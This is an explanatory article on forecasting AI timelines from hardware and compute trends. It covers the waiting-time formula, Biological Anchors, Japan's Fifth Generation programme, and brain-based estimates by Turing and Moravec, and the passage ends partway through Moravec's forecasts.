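# Forecasting AI Timelines from Hardware Generations and Computing Power

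## How computing power is turned into a date for AI

An AI timeline forecast estimates when an AI system with a stated ability will exist. Some forecasters survey researchers, run prediction markets, or extend trends in test scores. Another long-standing family of methods starts from computing power. The forecaster estimates how much computation the AI would need and how fast the available computation is growing, then finds the year when enough will be available. The estimate of available computation may be based on a planned line of machines, as in Japan's Fifth Generation computer programme of the 1980s, or on a trend in chips and budgets, as in Biological Anchors, a 2020 model by the researcher Ajeya Cotra.

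### Units and terms

The basic unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Forecasters measure the size of a computing job in total FLOP and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, costs about $30,000 and performs around 10^15 FLOP per second, according to *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing trends. That is roughly 3 × 10^22 FLOP in a year of continuous work. The largest training run on public record, according to Epoch AI, produced xAI's model Grok 4 and took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A single H100 would need almost 17,000 years for that, so developers run many thousands of chips at once. Numbers this large are easier to handle in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

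A hardware generation is a class of computers that share a basic technology, such as vacuum tubes, transistors or integrated circuits. Chip makers also use the word more narrowly, for each new product line. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at regular intervals. People often use the name for any steady exponential fall in the cost of computing, and AI forecasts mostly rely on this looser version because developers care about FLOP per dollar. The fall looks steady partly because it is averaged over several years, and a measurement over a single year could show almost no progress or a great deal. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts the gain in AI chip performance per dollar at 49% a year since 2023, but performance per dollar hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

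Training compute is the total FLOP used to make a model, and inference compute is what the finished model uses while it answers or acts. A developer can copy a trained model without training it again, but every use requires more inference compute. Extra inference can partly substitute for training. In the GATE model, one to two orders of magnitude more inference compute can replace about one order of magnitude of training compute. At the upper end of that range, a model trained with 10^30 FLOP and run for 100 times as long as usual performs like one trained with 10^31 FLOP. This substitution works only up to a few orders of magnitude, after which further gains require a larger training run. A forecast based on training compute alone therefore leaves out any ability gained by running models for longer.

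Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Studies that Epoch AI cites found that this requirement halved every 9 to 16 months. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) points out that the measured rate may depend on which test defines the "level of performance". Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the improvement in algorithms since a chosen base year. If a developer uses five times as much compute as last year, and better methods need only a third as much for the same result, effective compute has grown fifteenfold. Unlike better chips, which help only those who buy them, better algorithms improve the output of every chip already installed.

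### The chain of claims

With these terms, the argument behind a compute-based date comes down to five claims, each of which depends on those above it:

1. Computing gets cheaper.
2. Someone buys it, in rising quantities, to train AI.
3. Better algorithms get more out of each FLOP.
4. Ability rises with effective compute.
5. A certain amount of effective compute, the compute requirement, is enough for the AI in question.

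*Forecasting transformative AI*, Holden Karnofsky's 2021 lay summary of Cotra's model, places the date at the point when AI laboratories can afford the training run. Karnofsky estimated that training a model ten times the size of a human brain on the longest and hardest tasks would have cost about a million trillion dollars at the time, far more than the world's total wealth. Cotra's model projected that budgets could grow to a trillion dollars or more. For a trillion dollars to be enough, the price of the necessary computation would have to fall about a millionfold.

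The early links in the chain are the easiest to check in advance, because prices and budgets are recorded. Luke Muehlhauser, who studied AI timelines for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in 2016, observed that it is probably easier to predict how much computation a given sum will buy in twenty years than which kind of machine will deliver it. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six. Its figures also show training costs rising 3.5-fold a year and computation per dollar rising 1.49-fold. Multiplying these gives 5.2, close to the growth measured directly, though the figures cover different periods, so this is only a rough check. Future spending is harder to predict because it depends on decisions that companies have yet to make. A very large data centre takes about two years to build,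 so construction under way gives some indication of spending over roughly that period.

Algorithmic progress can be measured mainly in hindsight, and even then poorly. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. Combined with fivefold annual growth in physical compute, that interval implies that effective compute grows by a factor of 10 to 250 a year.

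Scaling laws, formulas fitted to relate a model's prediction error to its size, data or training compute, make part of the rise in ability with compute predictable. They don't show how a smaller prediction error translates into doing a job. The compute requirement is the weakest part of the forecast. Nobody can measure it before the AI exists, so forecasters use an anchor, a reference quantity such as the estimated computation of the human brain. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) credit compute-based models with stating their assumptions in measurable physical quantities in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review that language models largely drafted and staff checked. They also object that these models assume brain-equivalent compute would lead to general intelligence, which no one has demonstrated.

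### The waiting-time formula

Suppose the largest training run today uses an amount of compute C, and this amount grows by a factor g every year. After t years it is C × g^t. Setting that equal to the requirement and solving for t gives

years to wait = log(compute requirement / compute today) / log(yearly growth factor).

The logarithms can use any base, as long as the numerator and denominator use the same one. The units must also match. If the requirement is in effective FLOP measured against 2020 algorithms, today's compute needs the same adjustment, and the growth factor must include algorithmic progress.

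Suppose that a forecaster believes some AI system requires 10^32 effective FLOP, and that the largest run so far used 10^26. The gap is a factor of one million, or six orders of magnitude. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, the wait is six years. If it grows threefold a year, each year covers 0.48 of an order of magnitude and the wait is about 12.6 years. If the forecaster's estimate is ten times too low and the true requirement is 10^33, the date is delayed by only one year at the faster rate and 2.1 years at the slower one.

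| Gap to close | Wait at 3x a year | Wait at 5x a year | Wait at 10x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One thousand | 6.3 years | 4.3 years | 3 years |
| One million | 12.6 years | 8.6 years | 6 years |
| One billion | 18.9 years | 12.9 years | 9 years |
| One trillion | 25.2 years | 17.2 years | 12 years |

An error in the computing requirement shifts the forecast date by the same number of years however long the wait, while an error in the growth rate recurs every year, so the shift it causes increases in proportion to the wait. In the invented example, growth of threefold a year instead of tenfold adds 6.6 years. At tenfold growth, the forecaster would have to set the requirement too low by a factor of nearly four million to be wrong by as many years.

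Biological Anchors seems to have gone wrong in this way. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander describes the method as simple division. He compares its assumption that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year with the 10.7-fold rate that a later review derived from Epoch AI's data. Effective compute had to grow by about twelve orders of magnitude, which would take nearly 22 years at the assumed rate and under 12 at the review's rate.

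An error of one or two orders of magnitude in the estimated computing requirement hardly changes the forecast date, but the uncertainty can be much larger. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* notes that Cotra's own distribution for the requirement spans more than 20 orders of magnitude. A difference of 20 orders of magnitude moves the date by 20 years if computing power grows tenfold a year, and by about 42 years if it grows threefold.

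The formula also assumes constant growth, but growth may change. The size of the economy will eventually limit budgets that rise 3.5-fold a year. If spending levelled off and only chip performance per dollar kept improving by its recent 49% a year, a tenfold increase in physical compute would take nearly six years, compared with about 1.4 years at today's fivefold annual growth. More elaborate models therefore calculate year by year. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* lets the user set investment, hardware price-performance, algorithmic progress and the compute requirement, and returns a probability for each year instead of a single date.

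### Three claims to grade separately

"By 2035 computers will be powerful enough for human-level AI" can mean at least three things. It may mean that hardware of a certain power will exist by 2035 (the availability claim), or that this hardware is sufficient for human-level AI (the sufficiency claim). Many readers will also take it to mean that human-level AI will exist by 2035 (the arrival claim). These claims call for different evidence, so a reader judging a forecast should assess each one separately.

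Forecasts of when computing power will be available are the easiest to check. The forecaster names an amount of computing power, a price and a year, and in that year anyone can look at what is on sale or in operation.

Sufficiency is hard to judge because it depends on the software. AI Impacts' *How AI timelines are estimated* (2015) illustrates this with the board game Go, in which a weak program can compete with a strong one if it has much more hardware. By the same reasoning, general intelligence might need far more or far less computing than the brain performs. In Muehlhauser's example, engineers have probably had the computing power of a honeybee's brain for quite a while, but they still could not build a tiny robot that finds its own energy and builds a home with others in the wild. The right program might run on that hardware if anyone knew how to write it, so a missed date does not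 settle whether the computing power was sufficient. A success is more informative because it proves that the amount used was enough, though a smaller amount might also have worked.

A forecast also has to consider the cost of running an AI, which can be too high for almost anyone to afford even when the hardware is powerful enough to train it. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) argues that, even with every algorithm and data problem solved, AI could transform the economy only if computing were cheap enough both to train the systems and to run them for many billions of hours. It estimates that the economics still had to improve by about five orders of magnitude.

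Karnofsky concedes that Cotra's approach assumes computing power is the bottleneck. A developer must also hire researchers, run experiments and find a way to give the model an enormous number of attempts at the task that matters, which might be prohibitively difficult. AI could also arrive sooner than the approach predicts if someone finds a much cheaper method. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, he therefore separates the model's compute estimates from an all-things-considered view of when AI will arrive. A forecast with accurate hardware estimates can still get the date wrong. A forecast can also get the date right by luck if it overestimates both the computing power required and how fast available computing power will grow, because the two errors can cancel out.

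### Which event the date belongs to

Checking whether a forecast's date was right requires agreement on what was supposed to arrive, and forecasts differ widely on this. Many predict the date of artificial general intelligence (AGI), for which Sarma and colleagues require human-level performance at most economically valuable work. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* sets the threshold at 100% of cognitive tasks. Cotra predicted the date of "transformative AI", which *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes as AI with an impact comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Other forecasters predict when all work will be automated, or when something much narrower will arrive, such as an automated programmer that could take over the coding at an AI company.

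The choice of milestone can matter more than any parameter in the model. Sarma and colleagues report that in a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. A machine that is better at every task should be able to do every job, so much of the 69-year difference probably reflects how people respond to the wording.

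The forecast date also depends on how much the system is allowed to cost. Muehlhauser defines high-level machine intelligence as a system that can match the median worker in 95% of occupations after at most six months of training, at up to 10,000 times the cost of that worker. If the system had to cost the same as a human, the price of running it would have to fall by a further factor of 10,000. That would take four years if the price fell tenfold a year and more than eight if it fell threefold a year.

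A company may also develop a capability long before other firms use it, and the economic effects may take even longer to appear. Sarma and colleagues note that productivity gains from electrification reached American manufacturing two to four decades after factories first adopted it, though they warn that software spreads faster. So a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 could both be right.

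## Judging a forecast tied to a planned machine: Japan's Fifth Generation programme

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) began a ten-year programme to develop a "fifth generation" of computers that would reason from stored knowledge and talk with users in everyday language. MITI's forecast concerned a machine that its own engineers would build, with a target speed and a deadline, whereas most compute-based forecasts extend a trend that no single organisation controls. The engineers reached the target speed roughly on time, but the intelligent applications never got past the demonstration stage.

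### Why a fifth generation seemed due

*Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (Kahaner, 1993) reprints an explanation of how computer generations are usually counted by Yuji Yamadori, a director of the Japan Information Processing Development Center (JIPDEC), which did the early planning for MITI. The count follows the components: vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits, and then denser chips, which brought a "third and a half" generation and a fourth. MITI's planners departed from this pattern. Their fifth-generation machine would use the same densely packed chips as its competitors but would be new in how it worked and what people could do with it.

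Toda, a research manager at the telephone company NTT, distinguished components from functions in a panel discussion at the programme's launch conference in October 1981, published in JIPDEC (1982). He argued that new components replace old ones, as when transistors made vacuum tubes almost obsolete, while new functions add to existing ones, so a computer that gains the ability to communicate can still calculate. The next function on Toda's list was inference, and the regular arrival of new components gave little indication of when it would come.

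At least one earlier forecast based on the generation numbering had already proved wrong. Gaines reports in *Perspectives on Fifth Generation Computing* (1984) that in 1974 an analyst named Withington dated the fifth generation to 1982 and expected it to use magnetic bubble memory and laser holography. Bubble memory lost out to ordinary semiconductors. Gaines also quotes Rosen's complaint that, if components alone defined a generation, two of the most powerful computers of 1979–80 would belong to the second and third generations and a hobbyist's machine to the fifth. Szyperski, who chaired a German computing research centre, told the 1981 conference that the name "Fifth Generation" was a very good marketing idea.

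Gaines found a more serious argument behind the programme. The number of components on a chip was doubling every eighteen months, and manufacturers would soon be able to make more chips than professional customers could use. Only consumers could absorb the surplus, and they would buy enough computers only if the machines understood speech and ordinary language and had expert knowledge built in. This gave the computer industry a strong reason to want artificial intelligence by the 1990s, but it was not evidence that researchers would know how to make it by then.

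### What MITI planned

A committee of researchers worked on the plan from 1979 to 1981, holding more than a hundred meetings. According to a summary by Koichi Furukawa of Keio University, which Kahaner reprints, the technical goal was a prototype with a thousand processors that could carry out between 100 million and 1 billion logical inferences per second (LIPS). The machine would make many inferences at once, whereas conventional computers mostly executed one instruction after another. A logic programming language would connect the hardware to the software. The schedule allowed three years for basic technologies, four for subsystems and three for the complete prototype. MITI gave the work to a new body, the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT). Its director, Kazuhiro Fuchi, borrowed about 40 young engineers and computer scientists from Japanese computer companies for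 three years at a time.

JIPDEC's 1982 report described much more than a fast prototype. In the 1990s it envisaged, people would use fifth-generation computers in every area of life, and the computers' intelligence would "approach" a human being's. They would learn, make associations and draw inferences as people do. The applications included machine translation, speech and image understanding, question answering and intelligent robots. JIPDEC thought it natural to hope that such systems would appear in about ten years.

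The programme therefore made two loosely connected forecasts for roughly the same date, one for a machine and one for what it would make possible. In *The direction the FGCS Project will take* (1983), Fuchi stressed that AI research needed radically more powerful computers, which leaves open how much power would be enough. Haridi and Sundström, in *Some Reflections on the Fifth Generation Project*, describe the parallel machines as a way to meet the performance demands of advanced applications. But Furukawa's summary contains no calculation of how many LIPS a task such as translation would require. In terms of the waiting-time formula, the planners had a supply figure but no compute requirement.

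### What one logical inference does

In most programming languages the programmer lists the operations that the computer should carry out. In logic programming the programmer writes down facts and rules, and the computer works out what follows from them. ICOT started from Prolog, a logic programming language of the 1970s. A very small program might contain two facts and one rule:

- Aiko is a parent of Ben.
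- Ben is a parent of Chie.
- X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of some Y and Y is a parent of Z.

Suppose that a user asks whether Aiko is a grandparent of Chie. The computer proceeds as follows:

1. It matches the question to the rule and replaces it with two smaller questions: is Aiko a parent of some Y, and is that Y a parent of Chie?
2. It matches the first of these to the first fact, which makes Y Ben.
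3. It matches "Ben is a parent of Chie" to the second fact. No questions remain, so the answer is yes.

Each of these steps is one logical inference. A machine running at 150 million LIPS could answer 50 million such questions a second if it divided the work perfectly among its processors.

If the user asks instead whether Aiko is older than Chie, the program cannot answer, because it has no rule stating that parents are older than their children. It would still fail on a machine a thousand times as fast. A person must supply the missing rule, along with a vast number of others that people use without noticing. This is the problem of common-sense knowledge, and LIPS do not measure progress on it.

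Speed also helps less when the program has to search. Several rules may match the same question, and the computer may have to try them all. If each step offers ten possibilities, a complete search of eight steps takes 100 million inferences, or less than a second at 150 million LIPS. A search of twelve steps takes almost two hours, and one of sixteen steps takes about two years. A machine 5,000 times as fast can search fewer than four steps further in the same time. Good methods for ruling out unpromising paths can help more than a large increase in speed.

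### John McCarthy's forecast

The programme became famous in the West largely through *The Fifth Generation*, a 1983 book by Edward Feigenbaum and the science writer Pamela McCorduck. Feigenbaum was a pioneer of expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's rules to problems in fields such as medicine and chemistry. The book predicted that ICOT would largely meet its goals and that this kind of "knowledge engineering" would dominate computing by the 1990s. It warned that the United States would fall behind unless it organised a comparable effort.

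In his *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (1983), John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, judged two parts of the programme's promise separately. He called making parallel machines for logic programming "a straightforward engineering task" and had little doubt that ICOT would succeed at it. He was much less confident that computing would shift to the intelligent processing of knowledge within ten years. The planners had not said how intelligent the systems would be, and some goals, including common-sense reasoning, depended on scientific discoveries that nobody could schedule.

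McCarthy had also visited ICOT, where he asked who was working on common sense and was told "no-one". He doubted that the subject suited engineers on a three-year loan from computer companies. He warned the United States against responding with a project modelled on the Apollo moon landings, which had worked because its managers could foresee every stage and needed no new science. When nobody knows which research will matter, he argued, a central plan that cuts everything outside it is likely to cut the wrong research. He preferred to fund researchers who proposed their own goals.

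Common sense was McCarthy's own field, so he had an interest in saying the programme lacked it. Still, he made his prediction nine years before the result and gave his reasons. He was confident about the machines but doubted the other half of the programme. A sceptic who expected the whole project to fail would have been wrong about the machines.

### Speed and software

In *The Japanese National Fifth Generation Project* (1993), Feigenbaum and the computer scientist Howard Shrobe reported that the hardware and software together had a measured performance of 150 million LIPS, near the bottom of the planned range. The programme took eleven years instead of ten because MITI extended the last stage by a year for evaluation and improvement. With those small reservations, the speed forecast was correct.

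ICOT began with single-processor workstations called PSI, then built parallel inference machines (PIMs). Its first sequential machine ran at 30,000 LIPS in December 1983, according to Gaines, so the final figure was 5,000 times as high. Furukawa's numbers imply about 200,000 LIPS for one PIM processor, around seven times the speed of the 1983 machine, so most of the gain came from using hundreds of processors together. The comparison is rough because the two machines ran different languages. The IPSJ Computer Museum's *Start of the 5th Generation Computer Project for Knowledge-Based Information Processing* lists five PIM models, one with 512 processors and another with 256. The plan had called for a thousand. Furukawa expected a single large cabinet to reach 1 billion LIPS, the top of the original range, by about 2000, some eight years after the deadline.

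The software method also worked, after a major change. Prolog tries one matching rule and, if that leads nowhere, goes back and tries another. It had no built-in way for processes to run at once and exchange results, which Furukawa calls a serious problem. ICOT's Kazunori Ueda designed a language in which a process tests the available rules, commits to one and discards the rest. Processes can then run side by side without having to undo each other's work. His language became the core of KL1, the language of the parallel machines, and ICOT wrote a complete operating system in KL1.

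The change had a theoretical drawback, since a program that discards untried rules may miss answers that follow logically from its facts. Robert Kowalski, a founder of logic programming, had considered it a discovery that all computation could be treated as deduction. Hewitt (2009) denies this in *Middle History of Logic Programming*, citing concurrent computation as evidence. ICOT's move to committed choices at least partly fits Hewitt's view, although its working operating system shows that a language derived from logic was practical.

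ICOT invited foreign researchers to assess the programme in June 1992. Ehud Shapiro, whose work on concurrent logic languages had influenced KL1, judged that ICOT had reached its technological goals. Shapiro (1992) wrote that its applications showed that the approach was practical but did not show "its conclusive superiority" over the alternatives. He and others had hoped that ten years would be enough to settle that question.

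Bibel (1992) was more generous in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, calling the programme an outstanding success and concluding that its main hypotheses had held, including the idea that logic could serve as a common framework for designing machines and software. Bibel had shared Fuchi's vision of logic since they met in 1979, and the *Guide to the FGCS Project Evaluation Workshop* describes the foreign guests as researchers who had cooperated with the programme and encouraged it. Shapiro joked that the "Logic Programming Mafia" had come to persuade MITI to keep ICOT open. These ties are a reason to discount their praise somewhat and to give more weight to the failures they admitted.

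### Applications and the market

Furukawa lists applications that ICOT and its partners built for chip design, theorem proving, legal reasoning, genetic data and natural language, including a language-understanding system called DUALS. But Feigenbaum and Shrobe found that all the applications remained demonstrations that nobody had deployed. Gallaire, who had led a European laboratory with similar aims, writes in *Report on FGCS Project* that he had never believed ICOT could carry out very significant parts of its grand plan. He had expected to see at least some of the technology in use by 1992, but he found little.

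Bibel defends the project by arguing that the public mistook the vision of knowledge engineering for its final target. The formal goal was indeed a prototype and a set of technologies, which ICOT delivered. But in its report, JIPDEC expected wide use in the 1990s, and the funders presented the machine as an answer to low productivity and an ageing population. A reader in 1982 had good reason to take this as a forecast, which turned out to be wrong.

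The commercial result was just as poor. Bibel put the economic impact in 1992 at "probably close to zero" and conceded that an economist would have to call the project a total failure, although he thought its effects might become enormous in the long run. Feigenbaum and Shrobe found that Japanese computer makers, which had paid for staff and built parts of the machines, became disenchanted because the programme produced no stream of applications that customers wanted. In June 1992 the New York Times reported, in a story that Watkins reproduces in *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, that the government was offering the software free to anyone, including foreigners. Most of it still needed ICOT's own machines to run.

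Published accounts of the programme's cost differ. Ishikawa's *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (1993) gives ¥54.15 billion for 1982–1992, and Furukawa's figures for each stage add up to about the same. An encyclopedia entry, Akarinohon's *Fifth Generation Computer*, gives a little less than ¥57 billion for 1982–1994. The longer period includes a two-year follow-on project to spread the results, which probably accounts for most of the difference of nearly ¥3 billion. The entry's total is nevertheless lower in dollars because the two sources imply different exchange rates. Ishikawa's $416.54 million implies 130 yen to the dollar, while the entry's $320 million implies about 178. In 1981 the government had announced spending of about $450 million over the decade, according to Creative Computing (1984), so its actual spending came fairly close to the plan.

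For that money Japan also gained trained people and new research habits, but not the intelligent computer that had been forecast. Odagiri and colleagues (1997), in *Research Consortia as a Vehicle for Basic Research*, found that the programme spread knowledge well and that a temporary institute with borrowed staff suited a country where researchers rarely changed jobs. They still doubted it could serve as a model for later projects. Treleaven, in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, called it a major success because it improved Japanese software skills, changed how European governments organised research and produced a useful plan for future work.

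### Why the applications did not follow

McCarthy's explanation was that the necessary science was missing. Haridi and Sundström agree that the goals required breakthroughs in many areas, although they thought them achievable given what researchers knew by 1992. Treleaven, despite his praise, accepts that some estimates for speech processing were too ambitious. Gaines wrote in *Sixth Generation Computing*, a 1986 summary of a further Japanese proposal, that ICOT had concentrated on machine architecture and was doing no direct research on AI. That changed to some extent, as Furukawa's list of later work includes non-monotonic reasoning, an important part of common sense in which a system can withdraw a conclusion when it learns something new. But this was basic research, and it did not lead to an application that customers used during the programme.

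Feigenbaum and Shrobe partly blame the makers' loss of interest on the exclusive use of Prolog, a language outside the mainstream. The move to KL1 took ICOT even further from what most programmers knew. A company that wanted to try the software had to retrain its staff, buy unusual hardware and give up its existing programs. This helps explain why the technology did not spread, but it does little to explain why the demonstrations fell so far short of human intelligence, since ICOT's own researchers knew the language well.

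Ordinary processors were also improving fast. If a special machine starts out ten times as fast as a general-purpose one, and general-purpose speed doubles every eighteen months (the rate Gaines gives for the number of components on a chip), the lead disappears in five years unless its makers keep redesigning the special machine, with far fewer sales to pay for the work. By 1992 Stevens, in *Some Thoughts on the FGCS Project*, saw no performance advantage in special hardware for knowledge-based systems. Tick (1992), in *ICOT Evaluation Report*, noted that most foreign researchers regarded the lack of commercially competitive hardware as the main failure. The follow-on project largely accepted the point, since its main task was to move KL1 to standard Unix machines.

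This explains well why the machines failed in the market, but it doesn't explain the missing applications well, because faster ordinary computers should have made intelligent software easier to build. If computing power had been the only obstacle, somebody could have produced the translator and the conversational assistant that JIPDEC had described by running the same kinds of program on cheap workstations later in the 1990s, but nobody did.

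Shapiro put more weight on how ICOT developed its applications. The hardware and system software came first and left little time for anything else, and the applications came from what he called an artificial setup rather than from people who needed them. He proposed about 50 research grants a year for outside groups with their own problems to solve. The French mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions had warned at the 1981 conference that the planners did not seem to have consulted users enough. Toda had added that turning basic research into products would take more than ten times the effort of the research. Gallaire suggested a payroll package as a test, because its developers could compare its cost and performance with those of ordinary software.

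Better contact with users might well have given ICOT a few useful products, such as a chip-design tool or a legal database. It would hardly have produced a machine that could hold a conversation, because no user could have told the engineers how to represent common sense. The unfamiliar programming language, uncompetitive hardware and lack of users explain most of the commercial failure. McCarthy's explanation, which he gave before the evidence came in, remains the most convincing account of why the programme did not reach anything like human intelligence.

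### The Western response

Other governments took the Japanese forecast seriously enough to fund programmes of their own. The US Defense Department launched its Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983, partly to meet the Japanese challenge, and its aims included tanks that could navigate on their own. American companies formed a research consortium in Texas, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation. Treleaven describes Britain's Alvey Programme and the European Commission's ESPRIT programme as responses to the 1981 conference.

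These programmes differed in their methods and organisation, but their sponsors accepted the central claim that intelligent, knowledge-based computers would be decisive in the coming decade. The governments were reacting in large part to one announcement, though an observer in 1984 might have thought they had reached the same conclusion independently. Gaines noted at the time that Japan's record in cars and semiconductors made its planning credible and gave legitimacy to similar research elsewhere. That record showed that Japanese firms could engineer and manufacture, which was good evidence for the speed target but weak evidence for a breakthrough in machine reasoning.

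### What one programme can show

The Fifth Generation programme is a clear counterexample to the idea that intelligence follows once the planned hardware is ready. It also shows that a forecaster can predict a machine's speed correctly but misjudge its value, which depends on what competitors are selling when the machine is finished. Forecasters of special hardware therefore need to forecast ordinary hardware as well.

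The case is weaker evidence that people can predict hardware than it seems. MITI's target range spanned a factor of ten, and ICOT could make the prediction come true by adding processors until the machine was fast enough. Someone who extends an industry-wide trend has no such control over the result. A single programme, remembered mainly because it disappointed, is also a poor guide to how often such forecasts fail. Estimating that requires a larger sample that includes forgotten forecasts.

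A missed date does not show whether the hardware was sufficient, and 150 million LIPS may have been far too little. At 100 to 1,000 ordinary machine instructions per inference, a common conversion in the 1980s, ICOT's best performance comes to between 1.5 × 10^10 and 1.5 × 10^11 instructions per second. One H100 chip performs roughly 7,000 to 70,000 times as many operations per second, though logical steps and floating-point calculations are not strictly comparable. Today's translation and conversation systems run on large numbers of such chips and use neural networks that learn from data instead of hand-written rules. In Treleaven's view, neural networks were still at least seven years away when Japan chose logic. So in 1992 the programme may have lacked both the method and much of the computing power it needed.

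To test that possibility at the time, a forecaster would have needed an independent estimate of how much computing power intelligence requires. MITI's planners had chosen a speed that their engineers could plausibly build. Others, such as the roboticist Hans Moravec, based their estimates on the human brain and got much higher figures.

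## Choosing the hardware target: comparisons with the human brain

Some forecasters estimate how much computing would match the human brain, then ask when someone could afford that much. Alan Turing made an early forecast of this kind in 1950, though he focused more on memory than speed. Later forecasts came from Moravec, inventor Ray Kurzweil, and DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg.

### Turing's forecast for 2000

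Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, then decides which is the person. Turing predicted that in about fifty years a computer with a storage capacity of about 10^9 could be programmed to play this game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes.

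Turing based his memory figure on a guess about the brain's capacity. Estimates ranged from 10^10 to 10^15 binary digits. He favoured the low end and thought that the higher kinds of thinking used only a small fraction of that capacity. The Manchester computer then held about 165,000 binary digits, so he expected a 6,000-fold increase in memory. He doubted that computers needed to be any faster, because their parts already worked about a thousand times as fast as nerve cells.

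The remaining problem was writing the program. Turing wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and he calculated that at this rate sixty people might finish it in fifty years if they discarded none of their work. He preferred to write a simple program that could learn as a child's mind does, and then educate it.

Computers had the memory Turing specified earlier than he predicted, but they did not do as well in his test by 2000 as he expected. His 10^9 binary digits are only 125 megabytes, and larger computer systems held several times that by 1995, according to Moravec's *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000). The Dartmouth's *College hosts computer IQ contest* (2000) reported that humans still beat the programs at a contest held in Turing's honour in 2000, and *The status and future of the Turing test* (2001) counts the result as disconfirming his prediction.

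Strong evidence of a pass came 25 years later. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran 1,023 games in which an interrogator questioned a person and a machine side by side for up to five minutes. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was told to play an introverted young person who uses slang, interrogators correctly identified the human only 27% of the time. With the same instructions, the rate for Meta's Llama-3.1-405B was 44%. Without the persona, the rates were 64% for GPT-4.5 and 62% for Llama. Those rates also meet Turing's standard, although the undergraduate interrogators alone scored slightly above 70% against both models.

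Turing's threshold is easier to meet than it sounds. Interrogators in the same experiment were right only 77% of the time against ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, so it missed the threshold by seven points. The experiment also doesn't show whether 10^9 binary digits are enough. Llama-3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. At the usual 16 binary digits each, they take up about 6,500 times the memory Turing allowed.

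Turing made a more cautious forecast in a 1952 BBC discussion. IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game* quotes him as expecting "at least 100 years" to pass, which means until at least 2052, before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred. This doesn't contradict his 1950 forecast, which was about an easier test that lasted only five minutes and let the interrogator be right 70% of the time.

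### Moravec's calculation from the retina

Moravec worked on robot vision in the 1970s and found that his computer was hopelessly slow at it. He based his best-known estimate on the retina, because biologists understand it well and robot-vision programs do similar work. Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, reasons as follows:

1. The retina reports edges and movements in about a million patches of the image, about ten times a second. That makes 10 million detections per second.
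2. A robot-vision program needs about 100 computer instructions for each detection. Matching the retina therefore takes a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second).
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. Matching it should take about 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second.

Most of the uncertainty comes from the last step, which assumes that the rest of the brain does as much useful computing per cubic centimetre as the retina. Moravec called it "a risky extrapolation". The result applies to efficient programs that reproduce the combined function of groups of about a thousand neurons. Simulating every neuron would take more computing power.

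Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. Chess programs on ordinary computers need about 16,000 instructions per position, so matching Deep Blue would take about 3 million MIPS, or one-thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brainpower to chess with an efficiency of one-thirtieth. But the match hardly tests the brain estimate, because he had no independent measurement of that efficiency. If his estimate had been a hundred times higher, he could have said one three-thousandth instead.

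### How Moravec's target and dates changed

Moravec first estimated 10^12 operations per second by comparing switching in brains and in circuits. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004), he recalls working out in 1974 that an Apollo-scale project could reach that speed in about ten years by connecting a million single-chip computers.

Moravec (1976) estimated in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* that the human visual system performs 10,000 simple operations on a million-point image every second. The PDP-10, the standard computer in AI laboratories, needed at least 160 seconds for one such operation, which made it 1.6 million times too slow to match human vision. He thought that engineers could close a millionfold gap in ten years and that machines might match humans in the following decade.

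For his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec scaled up from the retina by neuron count and estimated 10^13 calculations per second. *The Universal Robot* equates this to ten thousand Cray 2 supercomputers. A decade later he scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and this raised the target tenfold again.

| When he made the forecast | Target (operations per second) | Expected hardware | Result |
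|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10^12 | A project costing a few billion dollars, in about ten years | Nobody funded it |
| Late 1970s | 10^12 | A supercomputer in about 20 years, given an effort like that of the weapons laboratories | The fastest supercomputers reached this speed by 1998 |
| 1988 | 10^13 | A $10 million supercomputer before 2010 | Virginia Tech built one for about $6 million by 2004 |
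| 1988 | 10^13 | A $1,000 personal computer by 2030 | $1,000 buys about 3 × 10^13 at the price of an H100 |
| 1998 | 10^14 | A home computer before 2030 | Close, and not yet due |

(In 2004 Moravec remembered the personal computer in the 1988 forecast as costing $10,000, but the book has $1,000.)

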